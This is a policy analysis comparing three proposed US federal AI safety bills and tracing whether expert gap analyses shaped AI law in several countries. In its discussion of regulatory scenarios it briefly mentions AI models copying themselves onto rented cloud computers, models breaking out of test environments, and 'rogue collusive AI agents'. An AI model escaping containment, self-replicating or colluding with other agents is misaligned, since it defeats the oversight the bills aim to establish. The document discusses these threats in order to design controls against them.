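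*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act sought to replace them with uniform national standards. The last row of the table is inferred from the paper's descriptions of the proposals.

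| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Bill announced on 3 December | Revised bill |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
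| Main power over developers | Binding standards, power to block a release, emergency orders to halt | Approval required before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Gap it would do most to close | Officials do not know what unreleased models can do | Doubt about whether officials may stop a release | Outsiders cannot check developers' claims |
| Problem likely to remain | Most measures would start 18 months late | A model can cause harm before anyone seeks approval to release it | Officials would have no federal standard to enforce |

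In June, the Commerce Department used export rules to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Any of the three bills could give the government a clearer basis for stopping a dangerous model, without a dispute over whether a question typed in the United States is an export. MONITOR would address this problem most directly. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which was officially voluntary under June's executive order.

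SAFE AI would better address the scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so someone in government might know about the danger before the model escaped. But officials would also need legal authority over the cloud provider to stop a copy that had already escaped. Under SAFE AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which would address the scenario in which AI makes a developer's research ten times faster.

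The 18-month delay would itself be a serious gap. Even if Congress passed SAFE AI in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could use emergency orders to stop a model almost as soon as the law passed, but for over a year would not have the evaluators who were supposed to detect the danger.

The sponsors mostly cite incidents and expert warnings. When she released the outline of SAFE AI in November, Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents" and a growing number of expert warnings (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited developers' loss of control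 over "rogue collusive AI agents" and said he had been hearing about the dangers for years. None of the three credits a particular gap analysis in these statements.

Legislators rarely credit think tank papers in press releases, though their staff may have read several. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues had recommended closer government contact with developers, and in 2025 CNAS had proposed that the government plan for compulsory information-sharing. Both ideas resemble parts of SAFE AI, but showing that the drafters took them from those papers would require early drafts, correspondence or interviews like those Meier and colleagues used for state health laws.

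### Comparing the routes

The table shows how far each finding had travelled by 5 December 2026.

| Place | Analysis available beforehand | What politicians cited | Law enacted | Evidence that the analysis caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Stress test, August 2025 | The Medicare breach | None confirmed | No new AI law to explain |
| United Kingdom | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, September 2025 | The need to intervene in an AI emergency | None; cyber bill unfinished | None found for NC12 |
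| California | Governor's working group, June 2025 | The group's recommendations | SB 53, September 2025 | The sponsor's own statement, though the report was not a scenario-based gap analysis |
| US Congress | Wasil and colleagues, 2024; CNAS, 2025 | Mythos, the summer's incidents, expert warnings | None | None found for the pending bills |

Comparing these places cannot separate the effect of an analysis from that of an incident. All of them had some kind of expert report, and the Hugging Face breach was news in all of them. Australia also had a breach of its own government's systems, and its ministers made the firmest promise, but its politics differ from Britain's and America's in many other ways. A better comparison would follow American states with similar legislatures to see whether those that had commissioned a gap analysis correct the harm requirement before those that had not.

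China changed its planning without an incident like those of 2026. Its national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, lists AI security incidents among the emergencies officials should prepare for. There is no public account of why the drafters included them, so the plan doesn't show whether gap analysis works there either. The plan is also not a statute, so although it may make AI incidents a ministry's concern, an analyst would still have to find the law that allows an official to order a company to stop a model.
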